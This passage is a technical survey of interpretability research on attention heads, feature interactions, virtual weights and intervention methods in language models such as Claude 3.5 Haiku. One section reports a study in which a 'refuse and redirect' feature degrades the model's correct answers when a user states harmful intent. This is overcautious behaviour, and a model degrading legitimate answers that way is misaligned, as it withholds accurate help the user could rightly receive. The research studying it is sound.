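To test this, Kamath and colleagues selected the heads with high loadings, about 3% to 10% of the total. They removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally" only from the calculation of those heads' attention scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for an aunt. This is good evidence that the features direct attention, because the heads could still have copied the name if they had attended to it.

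The researchers had to change surprisingly many heads, possibly because later heads compensate when an earlier one stops attending. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they got the same effect by changing fewer than half as many.

In a variation of the prompt, several pairs of features contribute independently to the attention score, so no single pair can account for it. When the aunt is called "Aunt Mary Sue" and the text ends with "Aunt Mary", the model predicts "Sue". A query feature for "Mary" interacts with a key feature for the token after "Mary", and query features for the names of aunts and uncles interact with key features for those names. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt or uncle", are weak. The study leaves out the effect of position, which probably matters when a text mentions two aunts and the model should attend to the more recent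 one.

Induction can work on rhyming words as well as repeated ones. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a tool for studying attention heads, describes a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that matches rhymes. It attends from the word "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The main query feature represents the vowel sound at the end of a line, and the main key feature represents a line break after that sound. The head then copies the line break, as an ordinary induction head copies a word.

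Feature pairs can also control when the model transforms information. The earlier graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku giving the opposite of "small" in French had edges from features for "small" to features for "large" but did not explain them. Kamath and colleagues traced these edges to a limited set of heads whose attention depends partly on an "opposite" feature at the query position. Suppressing that feature made "grand" (large) much less likely, and the model began to predict "petit" (small) or words with similar meanings, such as "faible" (weak).

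### Choosing an answer and checking a statement

Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The original graph showed only that the model copied "B" from the list of options. The new analysis showed that the heads responsible have high scores for keys with "correct answer" features. These features interact with the query-side bias, so the heads tend to attend to correct answers all the time. The features also interact with a query feature that is active when the model has to answer a multiple-choice question, which makes the heads attend to correct answers more strongly.

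The researchers validated the mechanism by reducing the "correct answer" features on option B and adding them to option A or C. They were less able to explain how the model recognises the correct answer. Features for 1945 as the end of the war and for the event itself seem to contribute, but error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens.

Negative pairs have a clearer role when the model checks a statement. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when the question says "red" instead. Kamath and colleagues found that two groups of heads compare the colour in the question directly with "banana". They found no clear evidence that the model first recalls that bananas are yellow and then compares the two colours.

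| Feature pair | Score in "concordance" heads | Score in "discordance" heads |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow (query) and banana (key) | Raises it | Lowers it |
| Red (query) and banana (key) | Lowers it | Raises it |

When concordance heads attend to "banana", they activate a feature for plausible properties of things, which leads to "Yes", while discordance heads activate a feature for discordant statements, which leads to "No". The difference between the two answers comes from which heads attend to the token. Many of the features that these heads read there are fairly generic ones for nouns, which don't explain the difference.

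To test this, the researchers took the yellow version and changed only the query-side input to these heads, lowering one "yellow" feature and raising one "red" feature. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No". Moderate changes were enough to flip the answer, unlike in the Batkin experiments. Scaling the output of a single head could also flip it, but changing "No" to "Yes" through a concordance head required stronger scaling than changing "Yes" to "No" through a discordance head. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, while one clear mismatch is enough to reject it.

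The same heads also distinguish "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". In this case, a query feature for numbers separated by intervals of 5 interacts with features for the second number. The model again seems to check a property of the sum without first calculating the answer.

A head that Luger and colleagues examined in the same model shows how a negative pair can arise between closely related concepts. They generated 185 sentences that each list four cities in one country and one foreign city, and then claim that all five are in that country. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any other city. In the residual stream, the vectors for a country and its own cities are somewhat similar, with an average cosine similarity of +0.17 (1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite). After the head applies its query and key matrices, the average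 falls to −0.47, which inhibits attention from the country's name to those cities. The corresponding average for foreign cities is +0.01.

This inhibition also affects text that researchers did not write to test it. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a", where an earlier head had written Zambia features, with a weight of 0.87. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. When they used other African countries instead, the median weight was 0.27. They caution that suppression of related places explains only part of what the head does, since many of its other examples do not fit the pattern.

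### Wrong answers under harm pressure

In the known-answer circuit, features lower the preactivations of the features that produce a refusal. In preliminary work that Anthropic published in November 2025, Purvi Goel and colleagues describe a different form of inhibition, in which a refusal feature interferes with attention to the correct answer.

The researchers wrote 129 two-option multiple-choice questions and paired each with a statement that the user intended to do something harmful with the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered every question correctly without these statements, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when they were included. The researchers call this effect harm pressure.

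Random guessing would give about 50% accuracy, and withholding the correct answer every time would give close to zero, so the model did not consistently choose the wrong option. It might have withheld the answer on about half of the questions, or the harmful statement might have disrupted how it chose. The measurements inside the model fit disruption better.

Goel and colleagues first checked whether the statement changed which answer the model internally treated as correct. The "correct answer" features became less active overall, but in about 93% of cases they were still more active on the correct option than on the wrong one. The heads that select answers gave the two options similar attention, often slightly more to the wrong one. This suggests that the model did not select the correct option as usual and reverse its choice near the end, because those heads would then have attended mainly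 to the correct option.

The interference came largely from one query feature, labeled "refuse and redirect". In ordinary text, it is active when the assistant detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. It interacted negatively with key-side features that detect harm, and had no significant interaction with the "correct answer" features.

The researchers compared this interaction with those of 1,000 randomly chosen feature pairs in a typical answer-selecting head. It was 3.4 standard deviations below the average. If the interactions followed a normal distribution, roughly one pair in 3,000 would be at least this negative. But a head can have tens of thousands of active pairs on a single prompt, so the interaction's strength alone does not show that this pair caused the errors.

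The steering experiments are more convincing. Reducing the "refuse and redirect" feature everywhere raised accuracy from 48.1% to 93%. Reducing it only on the query side of some middle-layer heads gave the same result, and attention shifted back towards the correct option. This makes it less likely that the improvement came from something other than attention, such as the model becoming less inclined to refuse in general.

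As with logits, only differences between attention scores matter, so the harm features can change the choice only if they lower the two options' scores by different amounts. The following invented numbers illustrate this.

| Feature pair | Correct option | Wrong option |
|---|---|---|
| Need to answer (query) and correct answer (key) | +4 | +1 |
| Refuse and redirect (query) and harm detection (key) | −5 | −1 |
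| Total | −1 | 0 |

The wrong option has the higher score here. The correct one would lead by 3 if the second row were −5 for both options, or if researchers set that whole row to zero by removing the "refuse and redirect" feature.

By the same arithmetic, making the correct option seem less harmful or the wrong option seem more harmful should also restore the correct answer. Raising the harm-detection feature on the wrong option brought accuracy to 81%, but lowering it on the correct option did not consistently help. Changing the harm-detection feature also required steering at more layers, and at earlier ones, than changing "refuse and redirect".

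This asymmetry suggests that the circuit is incomplete. Several features may detect harm on the correct option, so lowering one would leave the others active. Adding a strong signal to the wrong option, however, could be enough by itself. The researchers also found that error terms interact with the "refuse and redirect" feature, but they have not characterised how. Some of the inhibition may therefore come from information that the features do not capture.

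The base version of the model answered all 129 questions correctly even with the harmful statements. The effect therefore appeared during post-training, but it is unknown whether that training created the mechanism or adapted an existing one. Goel and colleagues found similar interactions when users listed medical symptoms or asked for help with a fake invoice. In the medical case, the model normally tells the user to see a doctor, and the negative pairs partly explain why it does not attend to the symptoms.

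The heads involved probably do much more than answer multiple-choice questions. When Luger and colleagues examined one of the answer-selecting heads on a broad range of text, none of its strongest examples were multiple-choice questions. The head seemed to copy whatever content the model had marked as relevant, for instance in sentiment classification or in a dialogue between two speakers. If so, a refusal feature that interferes with such heads could affect many tasks that require retrieving information from the context.

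### Why inhibitory pairs are easy to miss

A low attention weight is hard to detect from a graph. Researchers usually start from a strong edge, find the heads that carried it and list the feature pairs that contributed to those heads' attention scores. If a pair with a negative contribution has stopped a head from attending to a token, the graph may have no edge from that token to start from. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the negative contributions at every position, but they have to look for the important ones by hand.

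The number of pairs makes this slow. If 200 features are active at each position, a single head has 40,000 feature pairs for each combination of query and key. A 20-token prompt has 210 such combinations, or 8.4 million pairs per head. Sorting the pairs by size helps, but a large pair doesn't change attention if it raises every position's score equally. A pair that adds just 1 to a single position's score can change which position gets the most attention when the scores are close.

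Luger and colleagues point out that their analyses cover one query and one key at a time, so they cannot detect behaviour that depends on competition between keys. For example, a head could attend to a name if there is one and otherwise to the start of the sentence, by giving names a higher score. Analysing the start of the sentence alone would not explain why the head does not attend to it when a name is present.

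Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, account for competition between tokens by analysing the attention weight after softmax. They divide a head's input into signals, each the output of one earlier component along one direction that the head reads. They then remove the most influential signals one at a time until the head no longer attends to the chosen token. A signal can count as influential because it lowers the scores of competing tokens, so the method automatically captures one kind of inhibition. However, because the method starts from a token that receives attention, it would not explain why a head failed to attend to the correct answer under harm pressure.

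The resulting graphs are much smaller than those of the method's predecessor. When Gemma 2 2B had to work out which of two people receives something, the average number of edges fell from 7,086 to 215. A language model wrote descriptions of the signals, and 63% of those in GPT-2 Small passed a statistical test of interpretability, compared with 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma. The test is lenient, since it requires only that the description fit a signal's strongest examples better than it fits random text. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) also looks for interacting features without training SAEs.

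One behaviour can also involve many heads. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) divide a model's weight matrices into simple parts, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. The parts of the query and key matrices can belong to several heads at once. In a small four-layer model, one query part and one key part are active on almost every token and raise attention to recent tokens in most heads of the second layer. Their interaction is strong at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones. Ablating the query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended to them strongly.

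Another query part in the same layer shows why researchers need to examine both sides of a pair. It is strongly active on many linking verbs, such as "is" and "seems", but it usually affects the model's output only when a word such as "it" or "there" comes earlier. Its main partners are two key parts that respond to those words, and without them even a high query activation has little effect on attention.

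### Replacing attention with sparse units

Researchers would like units for attention that are as simple as transcoder features are for MLPs. The most developed attempt is Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa), which the OpenMOSS team describes in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025). They trained thousands of small heads, each writing along only one direction, to reproduce the output of a model's attention layers. In each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, about 32,000 Lorsa heads replace the original 32, and only the 128 most active ones contribute at each token.

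Many of these heads have a narrow function. When the model processes "36+62=", three Lorsa heads carry information about the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 fits all three. In Pythia-160M, He and colleagues also found a head that attends to an earlier subject and suppresses its repetition. In tests using automatically generated explanations, Lorsa heads were about as interpretable as SAE features, scoring higher in 6 of 24 comparisons and lower in 3, with no significant difference in the rest.

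In the conference version of the paper, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) add a description of a type of induction head that works with characters instead of whole tokens. They also report an early attempt to make every part of a toy transformer sparse, which revealed clear circuits that hold across prompts.

Lorsa simplifies what a head writes more than where it attends. Accuracy dropped when He and colleagues reduced the number of dimensions used to calculate attention scores, so they kept the original number and had groups of Lorsa heads share query and key matrices. Explaining why a Lorsa head attends to a token therefore still requires a long list of feature pairs. Most Lorsa heads were never active. The reconstruction errors resembled those of SAEs trained on the same layers, which suggests that both methods miss some of the same information.

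Graphs that combine Lorsa with transcoders show some of these pairs. In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026), the graphs for Qwen3-1.7B list the query and key features that contribute most to each attention node, both individually and in pairs. A researcher can thus follow a path from a token to the output and check why attention moved the information, without a separate analysis. Lin and colleagues do not report how accurately Lorsa and the transcoders together reproduce the model.

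It is also unclear whether Lorsa's heads are the right units. He and colleagues found that about 25% of them correspond to behaviour spread over several original heads, but Luger and colleagues know of no confirmed case in a real language model where a behaviour is hard to interpret in any single head but clear when a few are examined together. Both can be true, because a Lorsa head can draw on several original heads that are each understandable alone. Luger and colleagues also object that a head's output may be too complex for a single direction to represent. A head that turns "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2" might perform one general operation, but Lorsa would split it into many units.

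They propose testing such methods on heads that researchers already understand. One candidate is an early head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that links the two tokens of a year, links the parts of long words, and compares the positions of line breaks. A good replacement should separate these three unrelated functions and still reproduce the head's output. The head attends strongly between the tokens of years from 1000 to 1986 but not those of later years, and this difference is unexplained.

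Another approach is to make the model's attention sparse. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) did this by training GPT-2 further. To account for 90% of the influence between features that passes through attention, researchers then needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of query and key positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than in the ordinary model. Researchers can also skip most of the calculations, because most attention weights are exactly zero. However, the simpler circuits are those of the retrained model, and the original GPT-2 may work differently.

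## Links between features that hold across prompts

An attribution graph explains one output on one prompt. To learn how a model adds numbers in general, or what can trigger a refusal, researchers would prefer a wiring diagram, calculated once from the weights, that applies to any prompt. Ameisen and colleagues call this the "North Star" of circuit research and acknowledge that their own graphs fall short of it.

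Such a diagram should also help researchers study inhibition, because a table of weights covers every pair of features, including the inactive ones that single-prompt graphs normally leave out. In practice, the table contains so many meaningless links that researchers have to filter it, and the usual filters discard the strongest inhibitory links.

### The virtual weight between two features

The fixed part of the link between two features is their virtual weight. For features from a cross-layer transcoder, researchers add up the decoder vectors that the source writes before the target's layer, and take the dot product with the target's encoder vector:

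$$V_{s \to t} = \Big(\sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} d_s^{\,\ell}\Big) \cdot e_t .$$

Suppose a source feature in layer 3 writes $(1, 0)$, $(-2, 1)$ and $(-0.5, 1)$ to the outputs of layers 3, 4 and 5, and a target feature in layer 6 reads along $(1, 0)$. The decoder vectors sum to $(-1.5, 2)$, so the virtual weight is −1.5. If we ignore normalisation, each unit of source activation lowers the target's preactivation by 1.5 through this route on every prompt.

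The virtual weight covers only signals that stay at one token position. If a sarcasm feature in an instruction affects a politeness feature in the reply, attention has to carry the signal between them, so the virtual weight omits it. Researchers could calculate a similar fixed weight for each attention head, because the matrix a head uses to transform information is the same for every prompt. But, as Ameisen and colleagues point out, the effect on a given prompt would still depend on where the head attends, and signals can pass through several heads in a row.

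### Why a large weight can be meaningless

Because features overlap in the residual stream, almost every pair has some virtual weight, and a few of these accidental weights are large. If a target feature in a 4,096-dimensional stream had 10 million possible source features pointing in random directions, about six of them would overlap with it by more than five times the typical amount.

Training does little to remove such a weight if the two features are never active together. For example, a weight of +3 from the cake-recipe feature to the division-by-zero feature could exist without ever affecting an output. A virtual weight that is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour is called an interference weight.

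In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) produced interference weights in a network simple enough that the ideal weights were known. The network had to pass 100 features through 20 dimensions and reproduce each one. Ideally, each feature would have a weight of 1 to itself and 0 to all the others, but the trained network also had many nonzero weights between different features. The researchers then trained a second network from a different random starting point. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

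In that network, a weight's size was a fairly good guide to whether it mattered. In a more realistic version, which had to carry out a more complicated circuit with 128 features in 16 dimensions, useful weights and interference weights overlapped in size, so no size cut-off could separate them.

The same problem appears in language models. Ameisen and colleagues listed the largest virtual weights of a "say a game name" feature in their 18-layer model and found that many of the connected features had no clear relation to games. They also took 1,000 features from graphs of addition problems and checked their connections against about 150 million tokens of text. Even among the top one in a million positive weights, a significant proportion joined features that were never active on the same token. Some of those pairs might be active together in text outside the sample, so the result suggests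 interference but doesn't prove it.

Single-prompt graphs largely avoid the problem because an inactive source feature contributes nothing. Olah and colleagues say this was the main reason for developing them. But interference weights are still part of the model, and an unusual prompt could activate two features that ordinary text never activates together. One hypothesis is that interference helps explain adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a network fail. Olah and colleagues think alignment research can probably ignore interference weights, but they are not fully convinced.

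### Weighting links by how often features act together

The simplest way to filter out interference is to multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how much the two features act together in real text. Ameisen and colleagues use two such measures. The expected residual attribution, which they adopted from Dunefsky and colleagues, is

$$V^{\mathrm{ERA}}_{s \to t} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_t > 0)\, a_s\big]\, V_{s \to t}.$$

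$\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all tokens in a large sample of text, and $\mathbf{1}(a_t > 0)$ equals 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise. The result is the average size of the link's contribution, counting only tokens on which the target is active.

Weak activations often fit a feature's label poorly, so the researchers also give more weight to tokens on which the target is strongly active. This is the target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA:

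$$V^{\mathrm{TWERA}}_{s \to t} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\, a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\, V_{s \to t}.$$

Suppose a politeness feature has an activation of 8 on 40 of 100 tokens, and a dialogue feature with a weight of 1 to the politeness feature has an activation of 5 on the same 40 tokens. The expected residual attribution is $0.4 \times 5 \times 1 = 2$, and TWERA is $(0.4 \times 8 \times 5)/(0.4 \times 8) \times 1 = 5$. For the cake-recipe and division-by-zero features, both measures are zero, which is correct if the link never has any effect.

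When the researchers sorted the connections of the "say a game name" feature by TWERA, many more of the top ones made sense. Links to another game-name feature and to one for ultimate frisbee stayed near the top, while many unrelated features dropped out. But some links with extremely small virtual weights also scored high because the features occur together so often, so a high TWERA can reflect a shared topic more than a strong influence.

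The scores are still useful for telling similar features apart. In preliminary work that Anthropic published in May 2026, Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner examined two features that were active on "green" in a question about the colour of grass. According to the TWERA scores, one was connected to features for the hexadecimal colour codes used in programming, and the other to features for naming colours. Suppressing the colour-naming feature changed the answer from "Green" to "Red". Suppressing the hex-code feature had no effect on this answer, but when the researchers asked for the hex value of green, suppressing it changed the answer to the code for blue.

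They then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to predict which feature in each group would change an answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, the model scored 0.457 when given only the texts that most activated each feature. Adding the list of connected features improved the score to 0.381. With only ten groups, this is weak evidence that the connections contain information the labels lack. Most of the prediction problem remains unsolved.

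### Why both averages miss strong inhibition

Both measures give a link that always turns its target off a score of zero, the same score they give a link that does nothing. Suppose the politeness feature has an activation of 8 on 40 of 100 tokens, a sarcasm feature has an activation of 4 on 10 others, and the weight from sarcasm to politeness is −1.5. The two features are never active on the same token, so $\mathbf{1}(a_t > 0)\,a_s$ and $a_t a_s$ are zero on every token.

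There are two possible reasons for the lack of overlap. The 10 sarcastic tokens may have contained nothing to activate politeness, in which case the link made no difference. Or, as in the earlier worked example, politeness may have received +8 from other features, and sarcasm's −6 may have turned it off. The link would then be why the features never occur together.

A weaker inhibitory effect would score higher. The following table assumes that politeness receives +8 from other features on the 10 sarcastic tokens.

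| Sarcasm activation | Politeness activation on the same tokens | Expected residual attribution | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | −0.3 | −0.41 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Doubling the sarcasm feature's activation turns the politeness feature off completely, but the link between them then disappears from the diagram. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and compare it to the problem of inactive features in single-prompt graphs. A larger sample of text would help only if it included cases where the politeness feature is partly suppressed.

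The unfiltered virtual weights don't solve this problem either. In the sample of 1,000 features, large negative weights were more common among all pairs than among pairs that were ever active together. Successful inhibition would produce this pattern, but so could interference. Olah and colleagues trained a toy network on two sets of 100 features, with only one set active at a time. Some weights between the sets were very large and negative, even though the network only had to reproduce its inputs. This is probably because a threshold sets any negative preactivation to zero, so pushing an inactive feature further down doesn't change its output. A large negative weight between features that never occur together is therefore a reason to investigate, but is not by itself evidence of inhibition.

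### Two-digit addition

Researchers can also limit interference by studying only features active on one narrow task. This has worked best for addition, where Ameisen and colleagues could test every problem from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99.

The starting point was an attribution graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku calculating 36 + 59. One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. Another path works out the last digit. The "lookup table" feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 excites features for sums that end in 5. Together, a sum near 92 and a last digit of 5 give 95.

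When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98. The tens digit was still right, and the last digit was that of 9 + 9. The pattern is not perfect, because suppressing the final 9 produced 91, while 6 + 6 ends in 2.

To test whether these links hold for other sums, the researchers ran all 10,000 problems, kept the features active on at least ten of them, and examined the virtual weights between those features. Most of the links were now interpretable. For example, features for sums ending in 5 receive input from features for "7 + 8" and "6 + 9". All of these links operate at the equals sign, after attention has moved information about both numbers there. The corresponding diagram for the 18-layer model has 2,931 features.

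Restricting the features removes much of the interference by excluding unrelated ones. It also meant the researchers could label each feature by plotting its activation on every possible problem instead of guessing from examples. Using ordinary text, they had mistaken a "6 + 9" feature for one that represents any sum ending in 5. Features for sarcasm or refusals can't be labelled this way because there is no complete list of cases to plot.

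The "6 + 9" feature is also active outside arithmetic problems. Lindsey and colleagues found it in academic citations, including one for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so a volume's year is 1959 plus its number, and 1959 + 36 is 1995. Replacing the "6 + 9" feature with a "9 + 9" feature changed the predicted year to 1998. The "6 + 9" feature was also active in a table of astronomical observations, where the model had to add about 39 minutes to a start time at minute 6. These cases are good evidence that the link from "6 + 9" to "ends in 5" does not depend on one type of prompt. However, the link describes how the transcoder adds, which may not be how the model adds.

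### From kinds of harm to a general "harmful request" feature

Lindsey and colleagues used TWERA to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses harmful requests. They started from a feature that is active on many kinds of harmful request and followed its strongest links to earlier features. Many of these represented specific dangers, such as backdoors in hacking, and were active mainly in ordinary documents, not in conversations with an assistant. They also followed the links to later features and found features for refusing.

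As a check, the researchers made attribution graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts. Several dozen features were consistently influential when the model refused, and these features were also strongly linked to each other in the general diagram. Their output directions formed several loose groups, which suggests that refusal is more complicated than a single switch.

The researchers hypothesise that the model learns about separate kinds of harm from ordinary text and that fine-tuning then connects them to a general "harmful request" feature. As evidence, they report that transcoders trained only on ordinary text contained very few refusal features. But ordinary text contains hardly any refusals, so these transcoders could lack refusal features even if the model had them.

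The links in this diagram are excitatory, the kind TWERA detects well. A feature that completely switched off the "harmful request" feature would score zero and be missing from the diagram. This is a serious gap for safety research, because such a feature could explain why a model complies with a request it should refuse.

### Scoring every weight in a one-layer model

The most direct test of whether a weight matters is to remove it and see whether the model's predictions get worse. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) did this in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, using a transformer small enough to study in full. It has one layer, four attention heads and 2.9 million parameters, and was trained on English text and computer code. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features and corrected the remaining error on each token.

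They then wrote out every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and output logits, including separate weights for each attention head. There were about 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 times the number of parameters in the model. Because the model has no normalisation step, these weights and the error correction together reproduce its calculations exactly.

Turner and colleagues gave each weight two scores. Effectiveness measures how much the weight changes the model's output probabilities, whether for better or worse. For a weight $w$ that leads to the logit of token $j$, it is

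$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, w^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[s^2\, p_j (1 - p_j)\big],$$

where $s$ is the source's activation and $p_j$ is the probability of the token. Helpfulness is the average increase in the model's loss, or prediction error, when the researchers remove the weight. A weight with negative helpfulness is harmful, because the model predicts better without it.

For example, the model can complete the name "ACETYLCHOLINE", in which the token "E" follows "IN". But the largest direct weight from "IN" to any output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so any effect this weight has is harmful. Its effectiveness was about 1,000 times lower than that of the most effective weights from "IN", because other parts of the model reliably override it. When the researchers sorted the weights by effectiveness, "utions" dropped down the list, "E" rose to second place, and the top entries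 were plausible endings in capital letters.

Sorting did not always make such a difference. Even before sorting, the largest weights of a feature for Chinese text pointed to parts of Chinese characters. The largest weights of a feature for the ends of French and other European words pointed to Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness ranked those weights lower, but harmful weights were still mixed in with helpful ones.

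Across the whole model, the large majority of the most effective weights were helpful. In each type of link, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. The researchers then removed weights, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text. The intact model's loss was 3.38 nats per token (a nat is a unit of information, like a bit), compared with 8.32 for random guessing.

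| Weights removed | Increase in loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.070 |

Most of the weights are thus nearly irrelevant, but far too many remain to read. The 15% kept in the last row are about 50 million weights, 17 times the original model's parameter count. Keeping only 1% of the weights made the predictions much worse.

A better score would probably not solve this. Calculating helpfulness for every weight takes too much computation, so Turner and colleagues estimated it for a random sample of 7,765 weights, using a billion tokens of text. For 47.6% of the sample, removing the weight made predictions worse on average, though usually by a tiny amount. Keeping only 2.4% of the weights might preserve 90% of the total helpfulness, but this estimate ignores the effect of removing many weights at once. They conclude that the units themselves are the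 problem. For instance, thousands of separate weights between individual tokens might reduce to a few simple rules about languages or parts of speech.

Another option is to prevent unnecessary links from forming. The researchers cite work on transcoders that block most virtual weights during training, so that each feature depends on only a few earlier ones. They also cite a warning that a sparse circuit can be easy to read and still not match the model's own computation.

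### Recovering inhibitory links by removing them

Scores based on removing a weight can detect inhibition that co-activation misses, provided that researchers recalculate whether the target would become active. A simpler estimate, which multiplies the source's activation by the weight whenever the target is active, would again give zero for a target that inhibition has turned off. Turner and colleagues therefore calculate the change in the target's activation as

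$$\Delta f = f - \mathrm{JumpReLU}(h - s w),$$

where $f$ is the target's activation and $h$ its preactivation. In the sarcasm example, $s w$ is −6. If politeness has a preactivation of 2, removing the link raises it to 8, so $\Delta f = 0 - 8 = -8$. If nothing excited politeness, its preactivation is −6, removing the link raises it only to 0, and $\Delta f$ is 0. The calculation thus distinguishes the two cases that the co-activation averages treat as identical. Helpfulness distinguishes them too, as long as politeness affects the model's predictions.

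One feature in the small model is strongly active only on line breaks, mostly in blocks of code that declare variables. The line-break token has only a weak positive weight to this feature. The feature's largest positive weights come from positions in the text, but attention mostly cancels out their effect. The feature is selective for line breaks mainly because other whitespace tokens, such as spaces, inhibit it through negative weights, which are its most effective weights. Attention excites the feature about equally on line breaks and on other whitespace, and the negative weights then keep it inactive or only weakly active on the other whitespace.

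Inhibition is also common in the model as a whole. By the published totals, negative weights account for about 30% of all effectiveness.

However, the effectiveness score probably understates how strongly a feature suppresses an output, because the formula uses the token's probability after suppression, which is low when suppression succeeds. Suppose a feature contributes −5 to a logit and the token's probability is 1%. Without the feature, the probability would be about 60%. The formula gives an effectiveness of 0.12, but the measure it approximates gives an actual change in the output of 0.86. This may be why effectiveness was a better guide to pruning than raw weight size for every type of link except negative links from features to logits. Helpfulness does not have this problem. In this example, if the suppressed token would have been wrong, removing the link raises the loss by 0.91.

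The study does not show that the method can find one feature inhibiting another, because its one-layer model has links from tokens to features and from features to outputs, but none between features. Removing one link at a time would also miss cases in which several features suppress the same target, just as ablating one feature at a time does. Checking every pair would take a lot of computation, because the 30 million features of Claude 3.5 Haiku's transcoder form roughly 450 trillion pairs. But calculating $\Delta f$ for a single suspected pair takes little computation. Researchers could start with the large negative weights of a feature they care about and check, on tokens where the source is active, whether the target would otherwise exceed its threshold.

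An experiment with the board game Othello shows that inhibitory links to outputs can be found in a model's weights. A researcher trained a three-layer transformer with 600,000 parameters to predict legal moves on a 6-by-6 board, which it did with 99.3% accuracy. Without running any interventions, the researcher traced the strongest positive and negative weights back from the output for the corner square A1. One feature in the last layer had a strongly negative weight to that output. Activation data then showed that the feature was active when A1 was a legal move, except on the final move of the game.

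It seems odd for a model to lower a move's score because the move is legal. The researcher found similar features for other squares and suggested that they even out the probabilities when many moves are legal, as in the middle of a game. This would also explain why the feature is inactive on the last move, when the probability doesn't need spreading. The weights establish the sign of the link, but confirming the feature's purpose would require changing the feature and observing the model's predictions.

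## Testing and using circuits by changing features

An edge in an attribution graph predicts how changing its source feature will affect its target. To test this, researchers change the source's activation in the original model and measure the target feature and the output. In the running example, the edge of −6 from sarcasm to politeness predicts that ablating sarcasm will raise politeness's preactivation from 2 to 8. If politeness excites a feature for offering help, and that feature raises the logit of "Certainly", the graph predicts that the help feature and the logit will rise too.

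Researchers need such tests because, as explained earlier, a graph may not match the model's own mechanism.

### How far to change a feature

The simplest intervention is ablation, which sets a feature to zero to show what the model does without it. But in many experiments, Ameisen and colleagues found that ablation barely changed the output, so they used negative steering, which sets a feature to the negative of its original activation or to a larger negative multiple.

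The researchers tested the graph for "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which their 18-layer model completes with "DAG". Reversing the features for "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened a group of features that promotes "DA", as expected from the graph. But reversing the group that promotes an "A" in second place had little effect on the "DAG" logit, and they had to set it to −5 times its original activation to get a clear effect. That group contains a single feature, whereas the corresponding group for "D" contains six.

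Ameisen and colleagues suspect that they need such large changes because their interventions capture only part of each mechanism. If six features each contribute 2 to a target but the researchers have identified only two of them, ablating those two lowers the total from 12 to 8. To bring the total to zero, the researchers would have to compensate for the four missing features by setting the two they found to −2 times their original activation.

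### Changing a feature that writes to many layers

A feature in a cross-layer transcoder contributes to the MLP outputs of several layers, which makes it awkward to change. If researchers adjusted its contribution at each layer while the model ran, they could count the same effect twice. In the original model, layer 3's output may partly result from layer 2's, so changing layer 2's output also changes layer 3's. Adjusting the feature's contribution to layer 3 would then change layer 3's output a second time.

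Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They choose a range of layers, calculate the MLP outputs in that range with the feature changed, and hold the outputs at those values. The layers after the range run normally.

The choice of range affects what the experiment can show. Suppose the sarcasm feature is in layer 7 and the politeness feature is in layer 11. If the range covers layers 7 to 10, the politeness feature receives the full direct effect of the change, and everything from layer 11 onwards can respond. If the range extends to layer 13, the MLP outputs of layers 11 to 13 are fixed too, so the experiment misses much of the politeness feature's effect on later layers.

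Researchers can use this limitation to find where a feature has its effect. In the acronym graph, the "Analytics" features act mostly through groups in layer 13 and beyond. As the range grows, the effect of suppressing them should level off before layer 13 and then shrink. But for their main tests, Ameisen and colleagues chose the range that gave the largest effect on the output, which makes an experiment more likely to appear to confirm the graph.

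Iterative patching instead recalculates the features inside the range after each change. It includes the indirect effects that constrained patching leaves out, but errors build up because the transcoder repeatedly encodes and decodes the activity.

### What a confirmed edge shows

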